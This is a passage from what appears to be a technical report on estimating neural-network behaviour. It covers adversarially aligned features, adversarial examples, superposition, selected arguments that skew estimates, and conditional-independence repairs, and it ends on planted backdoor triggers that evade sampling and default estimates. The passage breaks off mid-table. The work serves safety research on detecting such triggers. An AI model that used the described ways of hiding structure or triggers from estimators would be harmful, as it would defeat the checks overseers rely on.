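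Hu, Peyrin and colleagues (2026), in *Finer-Grained Fixed-Key Differential Probability Distributions via Quasidifferential Decoupling*, address the problem by grouping corrections according to the conditions they impose on the bits. They keep each group complete instead of cutting it off at a fixed size, which ensures valid probabilities. For many of the paths they tested in GIFT, SKINNY and RECTANGLE, this also showed in more detail which keys allow the path. They still select corrections by size before grouping them, so the estimate can miss a dependence that appears only in the omitted corrections.

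## Allowing for features that an adversary has aligned

For several of the ciphers, an estimate was right on average over all keys but badly wrong for individual keys. Someone who can choose a computation's inputs or weights can choose them to make an estimate fail. The simplest way is to make many small effects act in the same direction.

### Independent and aligned shifts

Suppose 10,000 features of an input each shift an output by +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are independent and equally likely, each shift has variance 0.0001. The variances add up to 1, so the total shift is typically about 1. If every sign is positive, the total is 100.

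| Share of positive signs | Total shift | Default chance of a shift at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 1 | 16% |
| 55% | 10 | About 10⁻²³ |
| 75% | 50 | About 10⁻⁵⁷⁰ |
| 100% | 100 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ |

The sum of n shifts of size a is typically a√n if their signs are independent, but na if the signs all agree, which is √n times larger. Partial control is enough for an adversary to cause a large shift. When n = 10,000, making 55% of the signs positive shifts the sum by ten standard deviations.

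The default estimate is correct for random signs, and samples with random signs would confirm it. It fails because the adversary replaces the distribution the estimate is based on.

An adversary can also align features that have unequal effects. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of n inputs with weights w, and an adversary can change each input by at most ε. Random changes of ±ε typically shift the output by ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the adversary instead gives each change the same sign as its weight, the shift is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For normally distributed weights, the adversary's shift is about 0.8√n times as large as the random one.

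### The linear account of adversarial inputs

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered that changes too small for people to notice could make neural networks misclassify images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums, whereas early explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. In a weighted sum, tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the output.

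This suggested a fast attack, the *fast gradient sign method*. It computes how the network's loss (its training error) depends on each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.25 made a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of the altered digits and a neural network misclassify 89.4%, although people could still read them.

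When Goodfellow and colleagues trained the network on digits with random changes of ±0.25, it still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked digits, compared with 17.9% when they trained it on attacked digits.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measured the gap between random and adversarially chosen changes to an input. In d dimensions, a random direction typically has only 1/√d of its length along any fixed direction. So if the boundary between two classes is nearly flat, random noise can cross it only when the noise is about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change that would. For one of their image networks, √d is about 400.

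They also considered an adversary who can use only m randomly chosen dimensions, for whom the predicted factor is √(d/m). They tested this on four networks, averaging over 1,000 images for each, with m as low as one hundredth of d. The measured factor was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. An adversary restricted to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change only about ten times as large as an unrestricted adversary does.

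### Objections to the linear account

One objection is that many linear classifiers are not vulnerable. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, a 2020 survey, reports that Tanay and Griffin showed such classifiers can be built. Alignment helps the adversary only if the genuine evidence is weak compared with the adversary's changes. If real examples of two classes differ by 0.5 in every pixel, the difference between their scores also grows in proportion to n, and changes of 0.01 per pixel cannot overcome it.

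A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of its input space. The linear account predicts that an image and its altered version will lie in the same region, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they usually lie many regions apart, and that the attack crosses more regions than a random change does. This finding contradicts the strict version of the account, but it may be compatible with the results of Fawzi and colleagues, since a surface made of many small flat pieces can be nearly flat overall.

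High input dimension alone may not be enough either. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes tests on families of image datasets designed to isolate the effect of input dimension. Vulnerability to adversarial examples depended on dimension, but the data violated key assumptions of the existing geometric explanations. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) instead attributes this vulnerability to the high dimension of the sets of inputs that a network assigns to each concept.

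### Random weights do not prevent attacks

An adversary can exploit even an untrained network. Suppose an input has 10,000 entries of typical size 1, so its length is about 100, and the output is a weighted sum of those entries with independent random weights of variance 1/10,000. The output is typically about 1 in size, and the list of weights has length about 1. Moving the input against the weights by a distance of 1, only 1% of the input's length, can cancel a typical output. In a random direction, the same change would take a distance of about 100.

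Several theorems extend this to neural networks. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) considers random networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. It proves that in most of them, following the gradient from almost any input x for a distance of roughly ‖x‖/√d flips the sign of the output. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) shows that one gradient step is enough to flip the sign in random two-layer networks. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to networks with more layers.

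Cumulant propagation can therefore estimate the average output of a wide random network very accurately, even though nearly every input has a close neighbor whose output has the opposite sign.

### Many features in few dimensions

Recent work links vulnerability to *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature is a direction in the network's internal space. If that space has 100 dimensions, at most 100 directions can be perpendicular to each other, so if the network represents 10,000 features, most of them overlap. Activating one feature slightly changes the measured strength of the others.

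If the 10,000 directions are random, two of them typically overlap by about 0.1, so 25 features at full strength change the reading of another feature by about 0.5. An adversary could instead activate all 10,000 features at a strength of 0.01, choosing each sign to match the sign of its overlap with one target feature. This would change the target's reading by about 8, compared with about 0.1 for random signs.

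Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks on data with different numbers of active features. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack, with one exception where features were arranged in opposite pairs. Training on attacked inputs reduced both superposition and vulnerability.

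They suggest that ordinary training minimizes the average interference between features, while training on attacks minimizes the worst-case interference. A network can therefore have little interference on ordinary inputs but a lot on inputs that an adversary chooses.

Their evidence from ResNet18, a full-size image network, is less direct because they couldn't change its superposition and measure the effect. Instead, they used sparse autoencoders to count active features. In the last stage, a strong attack that takes many small steps raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while the fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. Adversarial inputs therefore don't always activate many extra features there.

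In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used an artificial task in which the correct answer is known even after an attack. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the evidence into fewer dimensions before choosing a class.

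If E is the compression matrix and w₁ and w₂ are the directions used to score two classes, the most effective small change from class 1 to class 2 is proportional to

Eᵀ(w₂ − w₁).

The attacks had a cosine similarity to this direction of 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This agreement is not very surprising, because the formula is also the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and the attacks follow a gradient. A stronger test removed the compression by giving every class its own dimension. None of 1,000 attempted attacks then succeeded, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

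Superposition also helped explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Between separately trained networks, 98% of attacks transferred when the data forced the networks to arrange their features in nearly the same way, compared with only 5% when the data did not determine the arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the final scores. They used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For ten classes, the correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. But the network with the two-dimensional layer classified only 59% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 89% for the one with ten dimensions.

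They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Their account also refines the linear one. Linearity lets small changes add up, and the overlaps between features determine which ones add up.

### Weights chosen for their behavior

The accuracy theorem for cumulant propagation bounds the squared error averaged over random networks. If this average is at most ε², at most 1% of networks can have a squared error above 100ε². But if an adversary draws N random networks and keeps the one with the largest error, the theorem implies only that the expected squared error of that network is at most Nε². If the adversary constructs the weights directly, for example to plant a trigger, the theorem doesn't bound the error at all.

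An adversary can also make the estimate's own errors add up in proportion to n rather than √n. Suppose the last hidden layer of a deep network has 10,000 neurons, and the estimated mean of each is off by about 0.001 in a random direction. The output is a sum of these neurons with weights of ±0.01. If the signs of the weights are random, the errors mostly cancel, and the output estimate is off by about 0.001. An adversary who knows the errors can choose each weight's sign to match the sign of that neuron's error, which makes the output estimate off by about 0.1.

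Sampling doesn't have this weakness if we draw the inputs after the adversary has fixed the weights. The usual standard error still applies, although sampling can miss rare events.

Tracking more cumulants may not solve the problem. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* considers a two-layer network with random weights in the first layer and chosen weights in the second. The largest cumulants may then be high-order ones, which the method leaves out.

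Training also chooses weights, so it can produce a network that is very unusual among random ones even without an adversary. Each step of gradient descent changes every weight in the direction that reduces the loss, so the effects add up. A random change of the same overall length typically alters the loss √n times less, where n is the number of weights.

### Separating structure from randomness

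Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured part, which training selected to reduce the loss, plus a random part. The estimator would account for the structured part explicitly and presume independence only for the random part. They take the idea from the mathematician Terence Tao's work on structure and randomness.

A small example shows why this separation can be difficult. Let R be a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix of independent random entries with mean 0 and variance 1/10,000. Let u and v be lists of 10,000 numbers, each either +0.01 or −0.01, and suppose the weights are

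W = R + 0.5uvᵀ.

A typical entry of R has size 0.01, while every entry of the structured part has size 0.00005, so looking at individual weights would not reveal the structured part. But if we multiply W by v and measure the result in the direction u, the structured part contributes 0.5 and the random part only about 0.01.

Anyone who knows u and v can therefore detect the structure at 50 standard deviations, but detecting it without them is much harder. We can't detect it from the largest singular values, because the structured part is too weak to stand out from R. Searching for the best u and v doesn't work either, because for almost any v, we can choose u to fit the noise and get a result of about 0.8, which is larger than the 0.5 from the real structure.

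This helps explain why Wu and colleagues think the estimator would probably need access to the training run or to the adversary's selection process. Some selection processes leave even less for the estimator to find. Suppose someone tries many random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. The Alignment Research Center points out that this network's high average may be pure luck, with no short, checkable explanation. An estimator that knows about the search can account for that luck.

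An adversary could also hide the structure. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. The Alignment Research Center concludes that analyzing only the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, which is one reason it wants to observe training.

The Alignment Research Center has considered describing the structure as a new probability distribution, chosen so that the actual weights look like a typical random draw from it. This would turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one. In the example, the distribution would have mean 0.5uvᵀ instead of 0. However, the center doubts that the idea works exactly as stated. A network might apply a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, to its own weights, and the useful structure could then be in the function's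 output instead of the weights. The center also says it does not yet fully understand any nontrivial example of identifying structure and using it in an estimate.

### The cost of allowing for an adversary

One way to allow for an adversary is to average over the inputs it would choose instead of over random inputs. Suppose a linear classifier's score for the correct answer follows a bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the classifier makes an error when the score is negative. Its error rate is 0.13%, but this rises to 16% if an adversary can lower every score by 2. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) derived exact error rates of this kind for large linear problems in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, counting only attacks that leave the correct label unchanged.

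To allow for features that an adversary has aligned, we need to know what the adversary can change and how they choose. For a deep network, we also have to estimate the attack itself, which can be far more work than estimating the network. Stevinson and colleagues ran attacks of 50 steps with 5 restarts, or 250 gradient calculations per input. Each gradient reuses the network's weights, so we cannot treat the chosen input as independent of them. The resulting estimate also applies only to that attack, and a stronger one could do more damage.

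We can bound the worst case without predicting the adversary's method. We assume that every effect the adversary controls aligns, which gives a bound of 100 in the example of 10,000 features. For a weighted sum, computing this bound takes only one pass through the weights. But the bound can be far too pessimistic for a deep network, because no single change to the input aligns with every neuron's weights at once. Goodfellow and colleagues ran into this when they penalized the sum of the absolute values of the first layer's weights during training. Even a penalty coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the ε they used for training on attacks, was too strong for the network to learn properly.

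The least demanding correction is to track one direction along which the features align. Suppose each of the 10,000 signs agrees with a hidden common sign 55% of the time and is otherwise independent. The default estimate gives the total a variance of 1, but the true variance is about 101. If we condition on the common sign, the total has a mean of +10 or −10 and a standard deviation of about 1. This requires one extra number per feature, or 10,000 in all, whereas a full covariance table requires about 50 million, one for each pair.

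The Alignment Research Center believes it can make a similar correction in the earlier problem of random half-spaces. Its method allows the planes to favor one direction, but we have to know that direction, and the center has no general solution for arbitrary covariances. If we can't trust a claim about how someone selected the weights, the center expects the estimate to take more computation by a factor of about the number of parameters, or about a billion times more for a network with a billion weights.

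## Revising the estimate once a correlation is known

Conditioning on one hidden sign corrected the estimate for 10,000 aligned features. The mathematician Terence Tao stated the general rule behind such corrections in a 2012 blog post, which the Alignment Research Center quotes in its 2022 paper. If two events have no obvious link, we treat them as independent. If they have a known link and we suspect no others, we treat them as independent once we fix whatever links them. For events A and B that both depend on a quantity S, this gives

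P(A and B) ≈ the sum, over every value s of S, of P(s)·P(A given s)·P(B given s).

This revised default is called *conditional independence*. It is still a presumption, so someone who notices a second link can overturn it in turn.

In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Gabriel Wu (2025) uses the rule to estimate the number of completed Sudoku grids. A grid has 81 cells, and each row, column and 3 × 3 box must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. A randomly filled row, column or box meets this condition about one time in 1,068. If we treat all 27 conditions as independent, we expect 0.00003 valid grids.

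The boxes don't overlap, so we can count the ways to fill them correctly. Once the boxes are correct, the cells a row shares with any one box all differ, which raises the row's chance of being correct to one in 353. Treating the rows and columns as independent given the boxes raises the estimate to 15,218.

Gabriel Wu stops there, but the estimate can be revised further. Three rows that pass through the same three boxes contain each digit three times in total, so if the first two rows each contain every digit once, the third must too. An exact count also shows that the first two rows are both correct about 2.5 times as often as independence predicts. The same holds for columns.

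| What we account for | Estimated number of grids |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00003 |
| The boxes | 15,218 |
| Every third row and column follows from the other two | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| The first two rows or columns in each set help each other | 6.66 × 10²¹ |
| True number | 6.67 × 10²¹ |

The last estimate is still based on presuming that the rows are independent of the columns given that the boxes are right, which is very nearly true.

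### Fermat's equation with fourth powers

Each Sudoku revision brought the estimate closer to the true value. Revisions can also move an estimate back and forth, as they do when the Alignment Research Center estimates the chance that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution in positive whole numbers.

Let a be at least as large as b. Then a⁴ + b⁴ lies between a⁴ and 2a⁴, a range that contains a⁴ whole numbers. Among these, there are a numbers of the form a⁴ + b⁴ and about 0.19a fourth powers. If the two properties are independent, we expect about 0.19/a² numbers to have both. For a up to 5, the range contains no fourth powers. Combining the chances from a = 6 onward gives 2.8%.

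| What someone points out | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6 | 2.3% |
| Multiples of a solution are also solutions | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

The first revision comes from checking a = 6 directly. The only fourth power between 6⁴ and twice 6⁴ is 7⁴, and 7⁴ − 6⁴ is 1,105, which falls between 5⁴ and 6⁴, so it is not a fourth power. This removes the half percentage point that a = 6 had contributed to the estimate.

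The second revision counts only pairs a and b with no common factor, about 61% of all pairs. If a and b had a common factor, dividing the equation through by it would give a smaller solution, which we would already have found. The third revision replaces the assumption that both kinds of number are spread evenly over the range, which raises the estimate by about 18%.

The last revision applies Tao's second rule, using the remainder on division by 5 as the link. When a and b have no common factor, a⁴ + b⁴ leaves remainder 1 for a third of the pairs and remainder 2 for the rest. No fourth power leaves remainder 2, so only the pairs with remainder 1 can give a fourth power. Fourth powers are four times as common among numbers with remainder 1 as among numbers in general. The revision therefore multiplies the estimate by 1/3 × 4, or 4/3.

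The same calculation for other divisors can raise or lower the estimate, multiplying it by 4/7 for division by 13 and by 16/3 for division by 16, so 2.2% is not final. Checking more small cases matters more than any of these corrections, because the chance of a solution falls quickly as a grows. After a modest number of checks, the Alignment Research Center puts the chance that no exponent above 3 has a solution at 99.99%. Fermat proved that there are no solutions for fourth powers.

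### Cubes

For cubes, the expected number of solutions for each a is about 0.26/a. These numbers add up to infinity, so the default estimate is that a solution certainly exists. Allowing for multiples reduces each term to 61% of its size, but the total is still infinite.

The formula mentioned in the first section overturns this estimate because it produces larger solutions from smaller ones. It replaces c with 3abc(a⁶ + a³b³ + b⁶) and changes a and b to match, so the new numbers are roughly the ninth power of the old ones. Solutions therefore come in infinite families, whereas the default estimate treats each value of a as a separate chance of a solution.

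Grouping events into families doesn't change how many we expect, but it changes the chance that none occurs. If we expect three solutions in some range and they are independent, the chance of finding none is about 5%. If they come in families of 100, we still expect three solutions but only 0.03 families, so the chance of finding none is 97%. The link is even stronger for cubes, where there can be no large solutions without small ones, so the probability of a large solution falls from 1 to 0 if there are no small ones.

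The Alignment Research Center considers this case unusual. The formula was known centuries before anyone proved Fermat's last theorem for all exponents, but it is far from obvious. Most equations with a few expected solutions have no similar formula.

### When true information makes a variance negative

Each of Fermat's revisions gave a possible probability. Some estimates become impossible when we add a true fact. Let X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of X − 2Y + Z is

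6 − 4·Cov(X, Y) − 4·Cov(Y, Z) + 2·Cov(X, Z).

Suppose all three covariances are unknown at first, and we then learn two of them.

| What we know | Estimated variance |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so all three covariances are set to 0 | 6 |
| Cov(X, Y) = 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Cov(Y, Z) = 0.9 as well | −1.2 |
| The same, with Cov(X, Z) set to 0.81 instead of 0 | 0.42 |

X and Z are both strongly correlated with Y, so they must also be correlated with each other. Because a variance can't be negative, their covariance has to lie between 0.62 and 1. This rules out zero, which was a reasonable guess before we knew the other two covariances.

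Tao's second rule repairs the estimate. If Y is the only link between X and Z, we can treat them as independent once we fix Y. For Gaussian variables, this gives

Cov(X, Z) = Cov(X, Y)·Cov(Y, Z) / Var(Y) = 0.81.

The Alignment Research Center gets the same value from the principle of *maximum entropy*, which is to choose the most spread-out distribution that matches what we know, so that we assume as little else as possible. When we know only means and covariances, that distribution is a Gaussian. The value 0.81 comes from an actual probability distribution, so the estimated average of a squared quantity can't be negative.

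A cruder repair is to replace any negative variance with 0. That would mean X + Z always equals 2Y, which is impossible here because the true variance is at least 0.04. This repair also discards what we learned from the two covariances, and the estimate of a sum would no longer equal the sum of the estimates of its terms.

### Longer chains

We leave covariances out to save work, and the error can grow with the number we leave out. Suppose five variables form a chain, each with variance 1 and a covariance of 0.9 with its neighbors. If we set the other covariances to 0, the variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ comes out as −2.2, which is impossible because a variance can't be negative. For the same alternating sum over a chain of 100 variables, it comes out as −78.2.

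The maximum-entropy repair multiplies the covariances along the chain, which gives 0.81 for variables two steps apart, 0.729 for three steps, and so on. The two variances become 1.06 and 5.8. For chains and other tree-shaped patterns of known covariances, this takes time proportional to the number of variables. The Alignment Research Center did not know whether an equally fast method exists for other patterns. Tracking every covariance works for any pattern, but it is slower.

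### Why the repair is hard to extend

With higher cumulants, even a slower method may not be available. Suppose X has mean 0, variance 1, a fourth cumulant of 100, and third and fifth cumulants of 0. Cumulant propagation sets the untracked sixth cumulant to 0, which gives X⁶ an average of 15 + 15 × 100 = 1,515. The average of X⁴ is 103. Now consider the square of 100X − X³:

E[(100X − X³)²] = 10,000 − 200 × 103 + 1,515 = −9,085.

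The Alignment Research Center gives −8,485 for this example because it uses 100 for the average of X⁴. Both estimates are impossible, since X⁶ is a square and its average can't be negative. The average of X⁶ must be at least 103², or 10,609. A variable reaches this minimum if it equals about ±10.1 with probability 1/103 and 0 otherwise.

Maximum entropy doesn't help, because no distribution with these cumulants has the most entropy. We can take a standard normal variable and, one time in a million, replace it with +100 or −100. This gives the required fourth cumulant almost exactly and barely changes the entropy, but it raises the average of X⁶ to about a million. As we make the replacement values rarer and larger, the entropy approaches that of a normal variable and the average of X⁶ grows without limit, so maximizing entropy pushes the estimate toward infinity.

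In other cases a maximum-entropy distribution exists but is hard to compute. Suppose we know the joint distribution of each set of five out of six variables and want the average product of all six. The Alignment Research Center knew of no way to approximate the maximum-entropy answer in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

Permanents present a similar difficulty. The permanent of a square matrix is the sum of the products for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column. The permanent of a covariance matrix can't be negative, but the sum of only some of its products can be. Suppose a 3 × 3 matrix has 1s on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. Two of its six products are −0.125 each, and the other four add up to 1.75. If we know only the two negative products and set the rest to 0, we estimate the permanent as −0.25, but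 the true value is 1.5.

The Alignment Research Center found a better estimate for the special case where the known choices are permutations that give the same result when applied in either order, but did not know how to extend it to arbitrary choices. An accurate estimate is also hard to compute in general. Christiano and colleagues cite a proof that it is NP-hard to approximate the permanent of such an n × n matrix within a factor of about e^(0.577n), which is 10²⁵ when n is 100. The proof doesn't rule out a coherent estimator, because an estimate can be inaccurate without being negative.

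### Choosing which true arguments to show

Even with a coherent estimator, a true argument can make an estimate worse by chance, as the first calculation did for the twenty digits in the first section. Someone can also make an estimate worse deliberately by choosing which terms to compute for us. Suppose a sum has 10,000 terms, half of them +1 and half −1, so the default estimate of 0 is exactly right. If a person computes only the 5,000 positive terms for us, every calculation is correct, but the estimate rises to 5,000, which is 50 times the typical size of a sum of 10,000 random signs. The person here chooses only which signs we see, while the adversary in the previous section chose the signs themselves.

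An estimate of a finite sum recovers once someone computes the negative terms, but an estimate of an infinite sum may never recover. Suppose we divide the xth sign by x^(2/3) and add up all the terms. If the signs are random, the total is finite and typically about 2 in size. But the positive terms among the first 300,000 already add up to about 100, and with more terms their sum grows without limit. The negative terms behave the same way in the opposite direction. Whatever arguments we have already seen, someone can use further true ones to push the estimate as high or as low as they like.

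The estimate can keep changing forever even if we can prove that the answer lies in a narrow range. Suppose we replace any total above 1 with 1 and any total below −1 with −1. If the terms we have seen add up to 100, the unseen terms are very unlikely to cancel them, so the estimate is close to 1. Further negative terms can bring the running sum to −100, which moves the estimate close to −1, and later positive terms can move it back.

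### Why a debate need not help

Letting two people argue for opposite answers works poorly if one side's arguments each move the estimate further than the other's. Suppose a sum has 3,000 terms equal to +2 and 6,000 equal to −1, so the true total is 0. On each turn, one side reveals a +2 and the other reveals a −1. After 3,000 turns, the estimate is 6,000 − 3,000 = 3,000. The first side has then run out of terms, and the second needs another 3,000 turns to bring the estimate back to 0.

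The Alignment Research Center proves this for an infinite sum with shrinking weights like those above. The arguments for a higher answer never run out, so the estimate grows without limit even though the true total is finite.

### Which quantities are at risk

The Alignment Research Center replies that an estimate can still be a reasonable belief if nobody selected the arguments to mislead. If someone did, we need to consider how they chose them. For example, if we know someone searched for the argument that would raise the estimate most, their failure to find a stronger one is also evidence. An estimator given only the arguments can't take this into account.

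The center also suspects that the problem affects only badly behaved quantities. It may mean quantities unlike the sum that results from dividing the xth sign by x² instead of x^(2/3). Those terms would add up to only about 1.64 even if every sign were positive, so no selection could move the estimate further than that, and the later terms would hardly matter. The center did not know how to state such a condition for quantities in general. The reply also offers limited reassurance about finite sums, which converge, but possibly only after someone has computed most of the terms.

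The center's goal depends on the suspicion being right. It wants an estimator that stays close to a well-supported estimate whatever other arguments people give it. How close depends on the problem. For the chance that some input makes SHA-256 output all zeros, it is easy to find arguments that shift the estimate by about 2⁻²⁵⁶, but one that shifted it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major discovery in cryptanalysis. The center says it would have to question the whole project if selected arguments could move estimates like this one as easily as they move the infinite sums.

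Two years later, Christiano and colleagues still listed selected arguments as an unsolved problem. They suggested penalizing an argument for each calculation it contains, so that a long list of favorable terms would count as a poor argument. This would help people search for good arguments, but it would not stop bad ones from distorting an estimator's estimates.

### Errors that an estimator cannot predict

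An estimator needs a rule for combining several arguments. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues tried to constrain that rule by stating precisely the requirement from the first section that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

They write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. Their first formal version, *iterated estimation*, requires

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

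whenever Π′ is part of Π. For the twenty digits, this means that when the estimate is 90.5, the best guess of the next estimate must also be 90.5, even though it will turn out to be 90.

The second version, *error orthogonality*, concerns correlations between errors and other estimates. It requires

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are both part of Π. If Y tended to be higher than estimated whenever the estimate of X was high, we could improve the estimate of Y by adding a multiple of the estimate of X. The condition on Π₂ is necessary because someone who has seen extra arguments can often predict the errors of someone who has not.

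Both versions have the same two weaknesses. First, an estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by detecting questions about its own estimates and returning the required answer, even if its other estimates were not sensible. Second, even the simplest equation that follows from either version contains the estimator's own code, so we can learn little from the equations about how it should handle an ordinary problem.

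### Testing errors over a known distribution

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the outer estimate with a real average over a chosen distribution of problems. An estimate f of Y is *accurate* with respect to a quantity X if the average of (Y − f)·X is 0, which means that adding a multiple of X to f can't reduce its average squared error.

For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard normal variables. The estimate 3c₂ has the right average, and its error is uncorrelated with the estimate. But the error is 2c₁, which c₁ predicts perfectly, so the estimate is not accurate with respect to c₁.

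Linear regression can combine several estimates in a way that meets these conditions, provided that we know how they overlap. Consider four normal variables with mean 0, where C₁₂ is the covariance of the first two, and so on. Their average product is

C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃.

Suppose one argument computes the first two of the three terms and another computes the last two. Adding their results counts the middle term twice. If the covariances are independent standard normal numbers, regression gives each result a weight of 2/3, instead of the weight of 1 it would have if the arguments had no terms in common.

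With 20 variables, the sum has 654,729,075 terms. A short argument can still cover an enormous number of them by multiplying sums together without writing out every term. To find the regression weights for two such arguments, we need to know how many terms they share. Christiano and colleagues proved that counting the shared terms is at least as hard as counting the inputs that satisfy a logical formula, a problem with no known fast solution. They conjectured that no other efficient way of combining the arguments would be exactly accurate either.

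One approximate method draws random terms from one argument and checks how many belong to the other. Its running time depends on how similar the arguments are. If two arguments cover exponentially many terms and differ in only one term, the method can take exponentially long.

Permanents exposed a different problem. We can estimate a permanent from the sums of the rows, from the sums of the columns, or from the sum of the whole matrix. Over matrices of independent standard normal entries, regression combines all three accurately. But for a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and eight 0s, it gives about −0.002, although a matrix without negative entries can't have a negative permanent. For matrices like this, a more natural combination is

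row estimate × column estimate / whole-matrix estimate,

which resembles the combined estimate for Hamiltonian cycles. It is never negative where it is defined, but it does not have the right average even over random matrices of 0s and 1s.

The choice of distribution is also arbitrary, since a single mathematical question doesn't come with a population of similar questions. Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy was the wrong way to formalize their principle, but they had no satisfactory replacement. Weaker requirements can be met. Eric Neyman used linear programming to construct an estimator for Boolean circuits that adds correctly and never contradicts a proof it has been given, though uninformative arguments can change its estimates.

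### Projecting each step onto a simple family

Another approach avoids combining arbitrary arguments. Gabriel Wu defines a *deduction-projection estimator*, which alternates between two steps. The deduction step computes exactly how the next part of the computation changes the current distribution. The projection step replaces the result with the closest member of a simple family of distributions. Without the projections, the answer would be exact, but the distributions would usually become too complicated to handle.

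If the family is all Gaussian distributions, the member closest in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance between distributions, is the one with the same means and covariances. Tracking means and covariances through a network can then be seen as repeated projection onto this family. Gabriel Wu compares it to *assumed density filtering*, an older statistical method that projects in the same way after each new measurement.

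Applying a ReLU to a standard normal variable gives a variable that is never negative, with mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. The closest Gaussian has the same mean and variance, but it is negative about a quarter of the time. A second ReLU doesn't change the true distribution, because it has no negative values. The estimator uses the Gaussian instead, so setting the Gaussian's negative values to zero raises the estimated mean to 0.485, about 22% too high.

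The estimate is wrong, but it is still the mean of a valid distribution. Projection onto Gaussians can't produce a negative variance, because every step ends with a valid Gaussian. Cumulant propagation loses this guarantee when it tracks third or higher cumulants. Gabriel Wu notes that it then no longer corresponds neatly to projection onto a simpler set of distributions.

The estimate also depends on where we project, so two ways of writing the same computation can lead to different estimates. If we apply ReLUs to a whole layer at once, we have to numerically approximate an integral with no closed form for each pair of neurons. We can avoid this by applying one ReLU at a time and projecting after each, but the extra projections are likely to make the estimate less accurate. Gabriel Wu prefers to apply the whole layer at once.

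Choosing a family also determines which correlations the estimator can represent. The estimator doesn't accept arguments, so a biased selection of them can't skew its estimate, but we also can't use an argument to add a third cumulant it missed. To include that cumulant, we would have to choose a richer family. Gabriel Wu suggests mixtures of several Gaussians, or sums of independent features that each vary along one direction.

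Christiano and colleagues also proposed this kind of approach at the end of their 2024 paper. Instead of fixing a family in advance, they would train a model of a network's internal activity, rewarding models that are consistent from one layer to the next and that explain the behavior of interest. They had not yet found a class of models rich enough for arbitrary behavior, or a precise measure of how well a model explains it.

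In May 2026, Wu and colleagues listed permanents, Boolean circuits and cellular automata (grids of cells that repeatedly update by a fixed rule) as settings for testing the limits of mechanistic estimates.

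## Estimating rare events when a trigger may be planted

A planted trigger, or backdoor, is a rare input pattern that someone has set up to make a computation produce a particular output. The default estimate can miss it because it presumes independence and so leaves out the link between the trigger and the output. Sampling can miss it too, since ordinary samples almost never contain the trigger. Someone who knows the trigger can still use it whenever they like.

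### Six flags and one trigger

Suppose a model produces a harmful output only when six internal flags are all on, and each flag is on for 1% of inputs. Presuming the flags are independent gives an estimate of 0.01⁶, or 10⁻¹². But suppose someone has planted a trigger that appears in 1 input in 100,000 and turns on all six flags. The true probability is then at least 10⁻⁵, which is ten million times the estimate.

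A sample of ten thousand random inputs has about a 90% chance of containing no trigger. We would then see no harmful outputs, as the default predicts. Testing the flags separately doesn't help, because the trigger accounts for only a thousandth of the times each flag is on.

Any two flags are on together about 10% more often than independence predicts, but their correlation is only 0.001. Detecting it reliably would take millions of samples, while 300,000 would give us a 95% chance of seeing the harmful output itself.

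Suppose we could compute the exact cumulants of the flags from the weights. The table gives the estimate we get by keeping the cumulants up to each order and setting the rest to zero.

| Highest order tracked | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| 1 (means only) | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² |
| 2 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹² |
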